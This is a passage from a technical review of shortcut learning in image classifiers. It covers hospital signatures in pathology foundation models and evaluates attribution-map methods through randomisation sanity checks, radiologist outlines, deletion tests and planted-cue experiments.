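The last column of the table shows the effect of one repair, in which the researchers blurred every image before training and testing. For CLIP, they removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most strongly to text and left the rest of the network unchanged. Removing one map raised the accuracy on trucks with a logo from 80.5% to 83.8%, and removing ten raised it to 85.0%, the same as on the original photographs. Removing twenty lowered the accuracy on both sets of images to 81.2%.

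A repair like this benefits every classifier later built on the network, but it can also remove an ability that another user needs, such as reading road signs. The team did not test the repair on the X-ray classifier, where an error would be most serious.

### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

The most thoroughly measured example in medicine comes from pathology. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, and the differences are visible in the digital slides. Several groups have trained foundation models on large numbers of these slides.

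*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten pretrained pathology networks using 2,000 small images of five cancer types from five medical centres. A simple classifier built on one of them, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 20 networks and 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the hospital could be identified from the networks' representations with 88% to 98% accuracy.

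These figures measure how detectable the hospital is. To test whether a classifier relies on it, de Jong and colleagues examined the errors of one that copies the label of the most similar images. If the hospital made no difference, about 20% of the images responsible for a wrong answer would have come from the same hospital as the test image. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such images did. Kömen and colleagues also found serious diagnostic errors in classifiers built on these networks. In BIFOLD's example, a classifier labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal with high confidence because the tissue came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue. The classifiers were experimental, so the errors did not change any patient's diagnosis.

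Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, measured both quantities. For each image, they found the five nearest images with the same diagnosis from another hospital, at an average distance d_SO, and the five nearest with a different diagnosis from the same hospital, at an average distance d_OS. The margin is

(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

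With distances of 0.3 and 0.2, the margin is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2. A positive margin means that diagnosis matters more than hospital in that part of the representation. On a collection of 20,400 images, the hospital was detectable with at least 91% accuracy in all 20 networks, but the median margin ranged from −0.44 to 0.20. In every network, at least 9% of the images had a margin of zero or below.

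To measure reliance on the hospital, Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly correlated. Networks with higher median margins generally lost less performance. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 on familiar hospitals and 0.64 to 0.85 on new ones.

A high detectability score is not enough to judge a single model. The hospital was almost perfectly detectable in four further networks, which represent whole slides, but on familiar hospitals their classifiers lost anywhere from 6.5% to 24.5% of their above-chance performance. The margin is also unreliable for judging a single network, since the one that lost least had a slightly negative median margin.

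Other studies are more favourable. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) found in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* that twelve pathology foundation models withstood realistic image changes better than older convolutional networks. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, reports encouraging robustness, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different staining. Neither result rules out a shortcut, because a network that tolerates colour changes when colour is unrelated to the diagnosis can still use colour when it predicts the diagnosis.

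Developers have also begun to retrain the networks to ignore which laboratory an image came from. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that this raised the average "robustness index" of ten networks from 0.72 to 0.87. The paper uses Kömen and colleagues' version of the index, which has a maximum of 1. The original version, by de Jong and colleagues, has no maximum, and any value below 1 means that images with similar representations share a hospital more often than a cancer type. A score of 0.9 is therefore good on Kömen's scale but poor on de Jong's. Both versions measure only the representation, so a developer should also check that a classifier built on the retrained network makes fewer errors linked to the hospital.

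### Searching a network's units by name

The pathology measurements work only if someone has recorded the hospital. SemanticLens can help when nobody has recorded the cue, because it labels a network's internal units with words. Its skin-cancer results came from searching for known nuisances, but an auditor can also inspect units that influence an answer yet match none of the listed words. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* found three such units for the class "ox" in a ResNet-50 trained on labelled ImageNet pictures. They responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks.

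A pixel map could have highlighted a palm tree behind one ox, but examining the palm tree unit also showed that the same cue supported other classes, such as "thatch" and "swimming trunks". The watermark unit mattered for "safe", "bulletproof vest" and a breed of terrier.

To confirm the finding, the researchers used an image generator to make pictures with these features but no ox. When a picture contained only a person, a palm tree or a cart, the "ox" score separated it from real ox photographs with an AUC above 0.98, so pictures with one cue rarely scored as high as real ox photographs. When all three cues appeared together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of the pictures. This is good evidence that the cues raise the score, although "ox" was not necessarily the top prediction. An auditor who repeats the test should check that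 the generator has not added an ox to the pictures with carts.

Switching off suspicious units was less successful in the skin-cancer network than in CLIP. The researchers removed 40 of the 512 units in one late layer. Accuracy on clean images improved slightly, but adding a red tint still lowered accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%. The remaining units probably still carried information about the cues. Retraining with artificial rulers, plasters and red tints worked much better.

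SemanticLens draws its descriptions from CLIP-type models. CLIP responds strongly to text and faces, so the descriptions may exaggerate them. Units in vision transformers are also harder to label, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde et al., 2025) nevertheless reports finding and reducing shortcuts in both vision transformers and convolutional networks, using four medical datasets.

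### Models that answer questions about images

None of these experiments tested a current general-purpose vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and answers in words. The CLIP results came from an older version that used a ResNet-50, and they may not hold for these models.

A vision-language model can also fail by answering from the question alone, which no pixel map would explain. A machine-written news summary, PulseAugur's *Chest X-ray AI models may not need images, rely on text priors*, describes a study in which some chest X-ray models, one with 119 billion parameters, did about as well as models that received only text. The summary gives no scores, so it is a reason to run a test but not evidence about any particular model. An auditor can test for this failure by replacing each X-ray with another patient's, keeping the question the same, and counting how often the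 answer changes.

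## Checking that a map reflects the model

Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's shows whether a model uses the image at all. Researchers can test an attribution map in a similar way, by keeping the image and replacing the model to see whether the map changes. A map that stays the same for any model is not evidence about a particular one, even if it looks sensible.

An attribution map can look sensible even when it doesn't reflect the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues compared the maps of an ImageNet network with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no classifier. For some attribution methods, the two looked strikingly similar. An edge detector traces the outline of a bird in any photograph of one, and a viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird can easily mistake that outline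 for an explanation.

A tiny network shows where such edges come from. It takes each neighbouring pair of pixels (a, b) in a row, computes ReLU(b − 2a) and adds up the results. In the row 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, every pair of equal pixels gives a negative number, which the ReLU turns into zero. Only the pair (1, 5) contributes, with 3. The gradient is −2 for the third pixel, 1 for the fourth and 0 for the rest, so the map marks the edge even though the network is untrained. Copyright tags, rulers and letters on X-rays consist largely of edges, so such false alarms are especially likely on the objects that an auditor already suspects.

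The method's settings can also distort a map. With a black baseline, a black border gets no attribution even if the classifier relies on it, and Grad-CAM's coarse grid spreads the attribution for a thin line of text over its surroundings.

### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back to the input in 17 stages, and recomputed the maps after each stage. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

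The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed. Its maps did not change even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, failed in the same way. For a model trained on shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

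In maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the ranking of the pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the pixel values, so background pixels with a value of 0 get a score of zero from any network. An auditor who displays only absolute scores could therefore mistake a random network's map for a trained network's. The same caution applies to LRP's basic rule, which often amounts to gradient × input.

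Whether a method passes also depends on how researchers measure similarity. One common measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), is 1 for identical pictures and about 0 for unrelated ones. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps of the ImageNet network stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

### What the randomisation tests can wrongly condemn

A correct map can look much the same for a trained network and an untrained one. A picture of a handwritten digit, for example, contains nothing except the digit, so a trained network relies on the digit and an untrained one responds to it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the picture. In one, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the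 espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted both photographs for an untrained network, but only the espresso for a network trained on the task.

So guided backpropagation does respond to the model in some circumstances. But the evidence is example maps compared by eye, the kind of comparison Adebayo and colleagues warn about. If a method gives the same map for a trained and an untrained network on an auditor's own images, that map still contains no information about the training, even if it happens to be correct. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the tests, but argue that a carefully designed version is too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

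Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the tests as a ranking, in which the method whose maps change most is the best. They prove that random noise does extremely well by this standard. Part of the SSIM formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. Two maps with a covariance of 0.5 get 1.01/2.01, or about 0.5. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of 0 and get 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. A program that ignored both the image and the model and printed random dots would therefore come out near the top. Plain gradient maps are noisy, which may explain part of their success.

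Randomising a layer may also change the network less than expected. ResNets have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores, and the LRP maps barely changed. A faithful map should stay similar in that case.

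Even without skip connections, strong signals from the lower layers tend to remain strong. Suppose half the inputs to a unit are ten times as large as the other half, and the large ones make a positive contribution. By their theorem, random weights give the small inputs a bigger total contribution only about 3% of the time. So a region that strongly activates the lower layers will usually still matter after the upper layers are randomized.

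Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomising the model affects the map, but can't rank the methods that pass. Some of these researchers helped to develop LRP, which does poorly in such rankings, but the proof about noise doesn't depend on that. Their argument explains why a good map may still partly resemble the original after randomisation, but a map that stays identical when every layer is random still fails the test.

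Test results for one kind of image may not hold for another. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) repeated the weight-randomization test on networks that detect a collapsed lung or pneumonia on chest X-rays. A method passed if its map from the fully random network was less similar to its original map than its maps of two different patients typically are to each other.

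| Method | Adebayo and colleagues | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The pass mark may explain some of the reversals. Speckled gradient maps of two different patients already have little in common, so it is hard for a random network's map to be even less similar. The images and networks also differed. An auditor should therefore run the test on the model being audited instead of citing a published result for the method.

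### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Radiology allows another kind of test because experts can mark the disease on an X-ray. Arun and colleagues measured how well eight attribution methods located the marked region, using 1,068 test images for collapsed lung and 1,486 for pneumonia. They treated each pixel's score as a prediction that the pixel lies inside the region and computed the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure similar to average precision.

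| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the marked areas in other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Separate network trained to mark the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average in the second row is the same picture for every patient, yet only XRAI, which combines integrated gradients over whole regions of the image, located disease significantly better than this average. XRAI also failed the weight test on both datasets, so the method that located disease best was one of the least sensitive to what the network had learned. On the pneumonia images, SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients located the disease better when applied to a random network than to a trained one.

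Arun and colleagues recommend using a separate network to locate disease. That is good advice for a doctor looking for a collapsed lung, but the separate network's output doesn't show what the original classifier relied on.

Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a larger 2022 study, led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta, that compared seven attribution methods with human readers on ten conditions. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which reuses the data, reports that the test set contains 668 X-rays of 500 patients from Stanford Hospital. Radiologists outlined each finding, and three others marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. One measure, the hit rate, is the share of findings for which the map's highest point falls inside the outline. According to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting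 Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Grad-CAM did best, but all seven methods differed significantly from the human benchmark.

In newer work, Grad-CAM still locates findings less accurately than radiologists do. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports Grad-CAM hit rates on 520 of the Stanford findings of 57.5% for a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. On 1,243 findings from two Vietnamese hospitals, the two models' rates were 32.7% and 22.4%. Results appear no better on three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist reviewed 150 Grad-CAM maps of a standard network. Of these, 37 highlighted the right slice of the scan and none pointed to the core of the lesion.

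The DenseNet-121 maps located 96.4% of enlarged hearts in the NIH images, but an enlarged heart covers a large area in roughly the same place in every patient, so a map that always pointed there would also score well. As a control, *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) proposes moving a same-sized copy of the predicted box elsewhere and measuring how much of the score remains. The paper applies the same control to the radiologists' boxes, because part of their score may also come from the size and usual position of a finding. Without such a control, hit rates for a large organ and a small nodule can't be compared.

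### When missing the disease is correct

Like the earlier benchmarks that reward maps for highlighting the labelled object, these compare the map with the disease and not with the model. Take a detector for collapsed lungs and an X-ray that also shows a chest drain:

| | Map highlights the lung | Map highlights the drain |
|---|---|---|
| Model relies on the lung | Faithful, counts as a hit | False alarm, counts as a miss |
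| Model relies on the drain | Misleading, counts as a hit | Faithful, counts as a miss |

Hit rates differ between the columns of this table, but they can't be used to tell faithful maps from unfaithful ones. A low rate could mean that the attribution method is bad, that the model uses a shortcut, or both. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It could realistically arise with collapsed lungs, because many patients have a drain that a model could use as a shortcut, and much of the drain may lie outside the area that a radiologist marks.

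*MedicalPatchNet* (2025) reports that four kinds of map all highlighted the chest tube in an X-ray that a model wrongly classified as showing a collapsed lung, and concludes that the model used a shortcut. That is probably right, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the four, Eigen-CAM, doesn't use the class score, so it would have highlighted the tube for any diagnosis. The tube's long, sharp edges may also have influenced the maps. Painting out the tube and rerunning the model would be a better test than making a fifth map.

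Disagreement between two models' maps is also hard to interpret. The attribution method may be unreliable, or the models may rely on different features even if they are equally accurate. Arun and colleagues, who count low agreement as a defect of the method, trained the same type of network twice on the same data and compared the maps. For collapsed lungs, the average structural similarity (SSIM) was 0.643 for XRAI and only 0.176 for SmoothGrad, while two networks trained to outline the disease agreed almost perfectly (0.976).

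*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no method can rank every pair of them in a way that is both faithful to each model and stable across models. Equally good models can rank two such features, such as a chest drain and a collapsed lung, in opposite orders of importance, so a faithful ranking has to change from one model to the other. Low agreement between maps after retraining is therefore a reason to test both models with edited images before blaming the maps.

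### What the mathematical guarantees cover

Researchers often prefer integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, because both have proven mathematical properties. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that two of these properties, completeness and linearity, don't ensure that a map can identify a shortcut. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the model's score minus its average score on the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

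Their theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the score responds when one input changes within a certain distance of its present value. It needs two main assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously, and at least some of the baseline lies beyond that distance.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with straight-line pieces farther away. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough.

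A model f with a single input t shows the problem. The input is the brightness of a watermark on a scale from 0 to 2, with t = 1 in the image and t = 0 in the baseline. By completeness, the attribution to t must equal f(1) − f(0).

| Model's score f(t) | Attribution | Change in score if t rises to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5t | 5 | +0.5 |
| min(10t, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| 10 × max(t, 1 − t) − 10 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

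Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, for any behaviour near the image and any attribution value, some model in the family they consider has both. An attribution of 5 or 0 to the watermark could therefore come from a model that responds to small changes in the watermark or from one that doesn't.

Therefore, no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing. If a rule flags every kind of watermark-dependent model with a probability of at least 80%, it also flags some models that ignore the watermark with a probability of at least 80%. Flagging 80% of models at random does equally well.

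The table also shows a limit of the theorem, which covers only changes too small to reach the baseline. With a single input, the attribution exactly equals the effect of removing the watermark, that is, of setting t to its baseline value. But with several inputs, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so an input's attribution can misstate the effect of removing it, as it did for the tag in the earlier model min(t, h).

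The theorem's definition of integrated gradients allows many baseline images, so it includes expected gradients. This is another reason to doubt the guarantee the COVID-19 auditors claimed for their maps, but their marker swap doesn't depend on that guarantee.

Attribution methods might work better on trained networks than on the worst-case models in a proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks for each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images. The image experiments tested single pixels, so their results may not apply to a copyright tag, which consists of hundreds of pixels that change together.

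For very small changes, the plain gradient does come with a guarantee, since it measures exactly that. For larger ones, the researchers recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For one input, they give a test that never accuses a model that ignores the input, and that detects one that responds to it with a probability of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here n is the number of runs, ε is the smallest effect that matters, δ is the size of the allowed change, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 runs give a 90% chance of detection.

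The number of runs the test needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In their example with a ten-pixel watermark, it needs about 20,000. An auditor can avoid this by treating the watermark as one object that is present or absent, which takes two runs per image. This is the intervention test from the horse and COVID-19 studies, and it is narrower because it doesn't cover every way the watermark's pixels could vary.

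### Deletion tests

A deletion test checks the map as a whole, as Bach and colleagues did with their Fisher vector classifier. A program removes parts of the image, starting with those scored highest on the map, and records how fast the model's score falls. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly.

Binder and colleagues ran such a test on three networks and 1,000 ImageNet images, replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches one after another with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three in the randomisation test.

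An attribution method can fail a randomisation test and still get a good deletion score, so the score doesn't refute the failure. If a method merely traces the edges of the most prominent object, its map won't change with the model, but blurring those edges will still harm almost any competent classifier. Running the deletion test on the output of an edge detector would show how much of the score comes from edges alone.

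The result of a deletion test also depends on what replaces the deleted parts. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the altered images are partly implausible and that different replacements give different measurements. The aeroplane scores in the work on SpRAy also depended on the filling. Like occlusion, a deletion test can underestimate the importance of a cue that appears twice in an image.

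One response to the problem of implausible images is to retrain. Hooker and colleagues' "remove and retrain" test, described in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), deletes the highest-scoring pixels from all the training images, trains a new classifier on them, and treats a large fall in accuracy as a sign of good maps. The new classifier is used to gaps, but it is a different model. If the original relied on a tag and the maps correctly highlighted it, the new one could learn to recognise the horse instead. Accuracy would then hardly fall, and the test would wrongly rate the maps as poor.

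Tests that keep the highest-scoring pixels instead of deleting them can give equally odd results. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, Grad-CAM scored 0.594 on such a test with chest X-rays, while randomly selected pixels scored 0.683. Random selection keeps a few pixels from every part of the picture, which may be enough for the model to recognise the whole. The paper advises caution with this measure because its ranking contradicted how the maps looked. That alone is a poor reason, since a map can look good and be wrong, but random pixels also outscored most of the methods, and that needs an explanation before anyone relies on the test.

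### A short checking routine

People can also manipulate maps on purpose to make them misleading, so an auditor should compute them from the original model and images instead of accepting finished pictures. The following checks then take little work for most classifiers:

1. Randomise the weights from the output backwards and recompute the maps for the same images. Compare them with the signs included, and use the similarity between maps of different images as a reference. Reject a map that doesn't change, but don't rank the others by how much they change.
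2. Put the output of an edge detector beside the map. If the two match, treat a highlighted tag or ruler as unconfirmed.
3. Compute the map with a second baseline or a second method that explains the same score. A cue that appears in only one of them may still be real, so add it to the list for testing.
4. If there are expert outlines, compare the map's score with that of an average outline or a displaced copy. Don't count a miss against the map until an edited image has shown whether the model relies on what it highlights.
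5. Cover the highlighted region with at least two kinds of filling, and do the same to other regions of the same size, some of which should have equally sharp edges. The highlighted region should have the larger effect with both fillings.
6. Train a copy of the model on images with a planted cue and see whether the method finds it, preferably using a cue as small or as faint as the one in question.

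## Searching for a shortcut that nobody suspects: experiments with planted cues

Researchers who plant a cue in the training images know what a faithful map should highlight, so they can measure how often maps miss a shortcut and how often they indicate one that isn't there. This isn't possible in a natural collection whose shortcuts are still unknown. Researchers usually train two models, one on images in which a single class carries the cue and the other on the same images without it. After checking that only the first model relies on the cue, they test whether the maps differ enough to tell the two models apart.

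Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used this design in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* to study an auditor who does not know what the cue might be. (Adebayo also led the 2018 study of randomisation tests.) The 2022 results were discouraging, but they support a narrower conclusion than they first appear to.

### Building a flawed model and a sound one

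The study's three tasks were sorting hand X-rays into five age groups, grading arthritis on knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. The researchers planted three cues, one at a time: a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", vertical stripes, and a blurred background. In the hand task, for example, the tag appeared only on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

A model trained on such images may not rely on the cue, so the researchers measured reliance with an intervention test. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model had not assigned to the cue's class, added the cue, and recorded the share that the model then assigned to that class. If the model classifies 180 of 200 such X-rays as "pre-puberty" after the tag is added, the score is 0.90. They counted a model as flawed if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three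 cues.

The team made maps with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, and compared them by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. They regarded 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They used three main measures:

- **Known cue:** the flawed model's map of an image with the cue, compared with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
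- **Unknown cue:** the flawed model's map of an image without the cue, compared with the sound model's map of the same image. A high value means that an auditor who sees only such images has little to notice.
- **False alarm:** the two models' maps of an image with the cue, compared with each other. A high value is bad, because only one of the models relies on the cue.

A variant of the third measure compares the sound model's map with the ideal "cue only" map, which would be the wrong explanation for that model. The table shows the averages for hand X-rays.

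| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, sound model against "tag only" | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted a tag that the researchers knew about. But the sound models' maps also resembled the "tag only" answer, with similarities of 0.41 to 0.81 across the three tasks. For dog breeds, the sound model's plain gradient maps matched that answer slightly better than the flawed model's did (0.76 against 0.71). So a highlighted tag in such a map is poor evidence that the model relies on the tag.

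The maps largely missed the blur, with known-cue similarities of 0.13 to 0.35 across the tasks. How badly they missed it is uncertain, because an appendix table lists 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays.

The study also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV, a concept-based method, needs a set of pictures that share a feature, such as a tag. It finds the direction in the network's internal features that separates these pictures from others, and measures how the class score changes along that direction. It detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it was less prone to false alarms than the maps. However, the auditor must already suspect the tag to test for it. The other method ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. It brought more tagged training images to the top, but the auditor had to start with a tagged test image.

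### What the unknown-cue test leaves out

These similarity scores compare each map with an ideal one that is dark everywhere except at the tag. Even a blank map would score well, because it would match the ideal over most of the picture. A false-alarm value of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the maps would mislead someone. The gap between the scores for the flawed and sound models is more informative, and for the tag it was never more than 0.21.

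The unknown-cue values have a different problem, which is that retraining alone could explain them. For three of the four methods, the values on hand X-rays were below 0.4, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the two models' maps differed even on images without the tag. Arun and colleagues found that maps can also differ a lot between two networks trained on the same data. The same comparison between two sound models is needed to tell whether a value of 0.37 reflects the tag or only retraining.

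The choice of images matters more. Most methods can show a cue only in images that contain it, but the unknown-cue measure uses only images without it. The measure therefore represents an auditor who never looks at an image with the cue, rather than one who looks at such an image without suspecting anything.

A survey of the whole collection includes the tagged images, whether or not anyone suspects the tag. Researchers found the padding around the aeroplanes this way, without looking for it. The paper recommends computing maps for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class that the cue indicates. A survey of every class meets both conditions even when nobody suspects a cue.

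Grouping the maps within each class may not be enough, though. Pahde et al. explain that this approach assumes a model behaves differently on affected images than on clean ones, but here every pre-puberty X-ray had the tag. Average maps are the better check in such cases.

A survey of test images will also miss a cue that occurs only in the training images, for example because the hospital has since stopped using the tag. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers put a red square in the bottom-right corner of training images of sheep but left the test images unchanged. The model then often mistook ordinary sheep for cows. A map of the test image couldn't reveal the cause, because the image didn't contain the square. The researchers' method instead identifies which training images, and which regions within them, influenced the answer. It gave the square more importance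 as they added it to more of the training images. An auditor with access to the training data should therefore survey those images as well.

### Can a computer recognise the flawed model?

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to the study by asking whether the maps contain any information that separates flawed models from sound ones, even if people can't see it. They replaced the human auditor with a second classifier that predicts from a map which kind of model produced it. For each cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained the second classifier on maps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each.

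The table shows its accuracy with integrated gradients; chance is 0.5. The "hardest images" lacked the cue and came from classes where the researchers had not planted it.

| Cue | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, hardest images | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

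The maps contained information about the flaw, even for images where people would see no obvious sign of it. This contradicts the strongest reading of the earlier result, that maps of clean images contain no information about a shortcut.

The reply also exposed a weakness in the similarity measures. The researchers created "maps" of random noise. The second classifier was right about these 51% of the time, as it should be, but the noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure and 0.996 on the other two. The likely reason is the constant C in the SSIM formula. If C is 0.01 and both maps have a variance of only 0.0002, two unrelated maps score 0.01/0.0104, or about 0.96. Adebayo and colleagues report values near zero for random images, so the result evidently depends on how a program scales the maps.

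But the second classifier had a large advantage over any real auditor. It had learned from 140 models that the researchers had labelled as flawed or sound, and the flawed ones all shared the cue it later had to detect. Someone looking for an unsuspected shortcut has no such examples. The experiment would have been closer to a real audit if the classifier had learned from models that relied on squares and then had to recognise models that relied on stripes. The two studies are therefore compatible, since maps can contain traces of an unknown shortcut that an auditor has no practical way to read.

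### Making sure that only the cue can work

A planted cue doesn't always determine what an attribution map should show. If the planted tag and the bones both indicate a child's age, a flawed model may use both, and a faithful map should then highlight both. Scoring that map against an ideal that highlights only the tag would wrongly penalise it.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) criticize earlier tests, including the one in Yang's (2019) *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. Yang pasted objects onto backgrounds, expected the object to receive a high score when it correlated with the label, and concluded that some methods are more prone to false positives than others. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model could have relied entirely on the background. They also retrained a model on a dog-and-bird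 dataset from another benchmark and found that the animal alone or the background alone was enough for high accuracy.

The researchers randomly assigned labels to photographs of two bird species, so that the birds themselves carried no information about the label. They then added a cue to every image with one of the two labels. Any model that scores well above 50% on new images must use the cue. With 200 test images, a model that ignores the cue has practically no chance of reaching 95%.

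The researchers trained 100 models with five kinds of cue: a watermark, blur, a brightness change, a colour shift and pixel noise. About 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, nearly all of an attribution map's score should lie in the area where the cue can appear. SHAP came closest, averaging 69%, but that area covered 40% of the image on average, so a uniform map would have placed 40% there. Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse.

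The maps also revealed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A model can use a missing watermark as evidence for the other class, but the map then has little to highlight except ordinary background. In most combinations of cue and method, making the cue more visible did not consistently raise the score. The exception was SHAP with watermarks, which worked better on larger watermarks, although auditors most need help with cues that are hard to see.

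The design also covers models that rely only partly on the cue. Suppose the researchers keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, and a model still reaches 100% accuracy. By the Shapley rule, the cue should then get at least 1.5 − r of the total importance, which is 70% when r = 0.8. SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values, but it followed this pattern only for watermarks.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested a similar question on classifiers trained to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark area in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images. Their main measure was the share of the cue's pixels that fell within the highest-scoring 10% of the map. SHAP did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the lines. It scores whole regions of an image, and a small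 tag fits into one region more easily than a long thin line does.

Attri-Net had the best overall results. This classifier first computes a map for each disease, then bases its answer on those maps. It often highlighted signs of the enlarged heart as well as the cue. Developers can't use Attri-Net to explain an existing network, because they have to train it in place of that network.

Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training images had contained the cue. The researchers count this as a failure, but that may be too harsh. They say they kept only test images whose predicted class changed when they added the cue. If they also applied this rule to models trained without the cue, then the cue did affect those predictions, and a map that highlighted it was not a false alarm.

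In both studies, SHAP was good at finding small, visible tags, but neither provides evidence that it reliably finds faint or widespread cues.

### What people do with the maps

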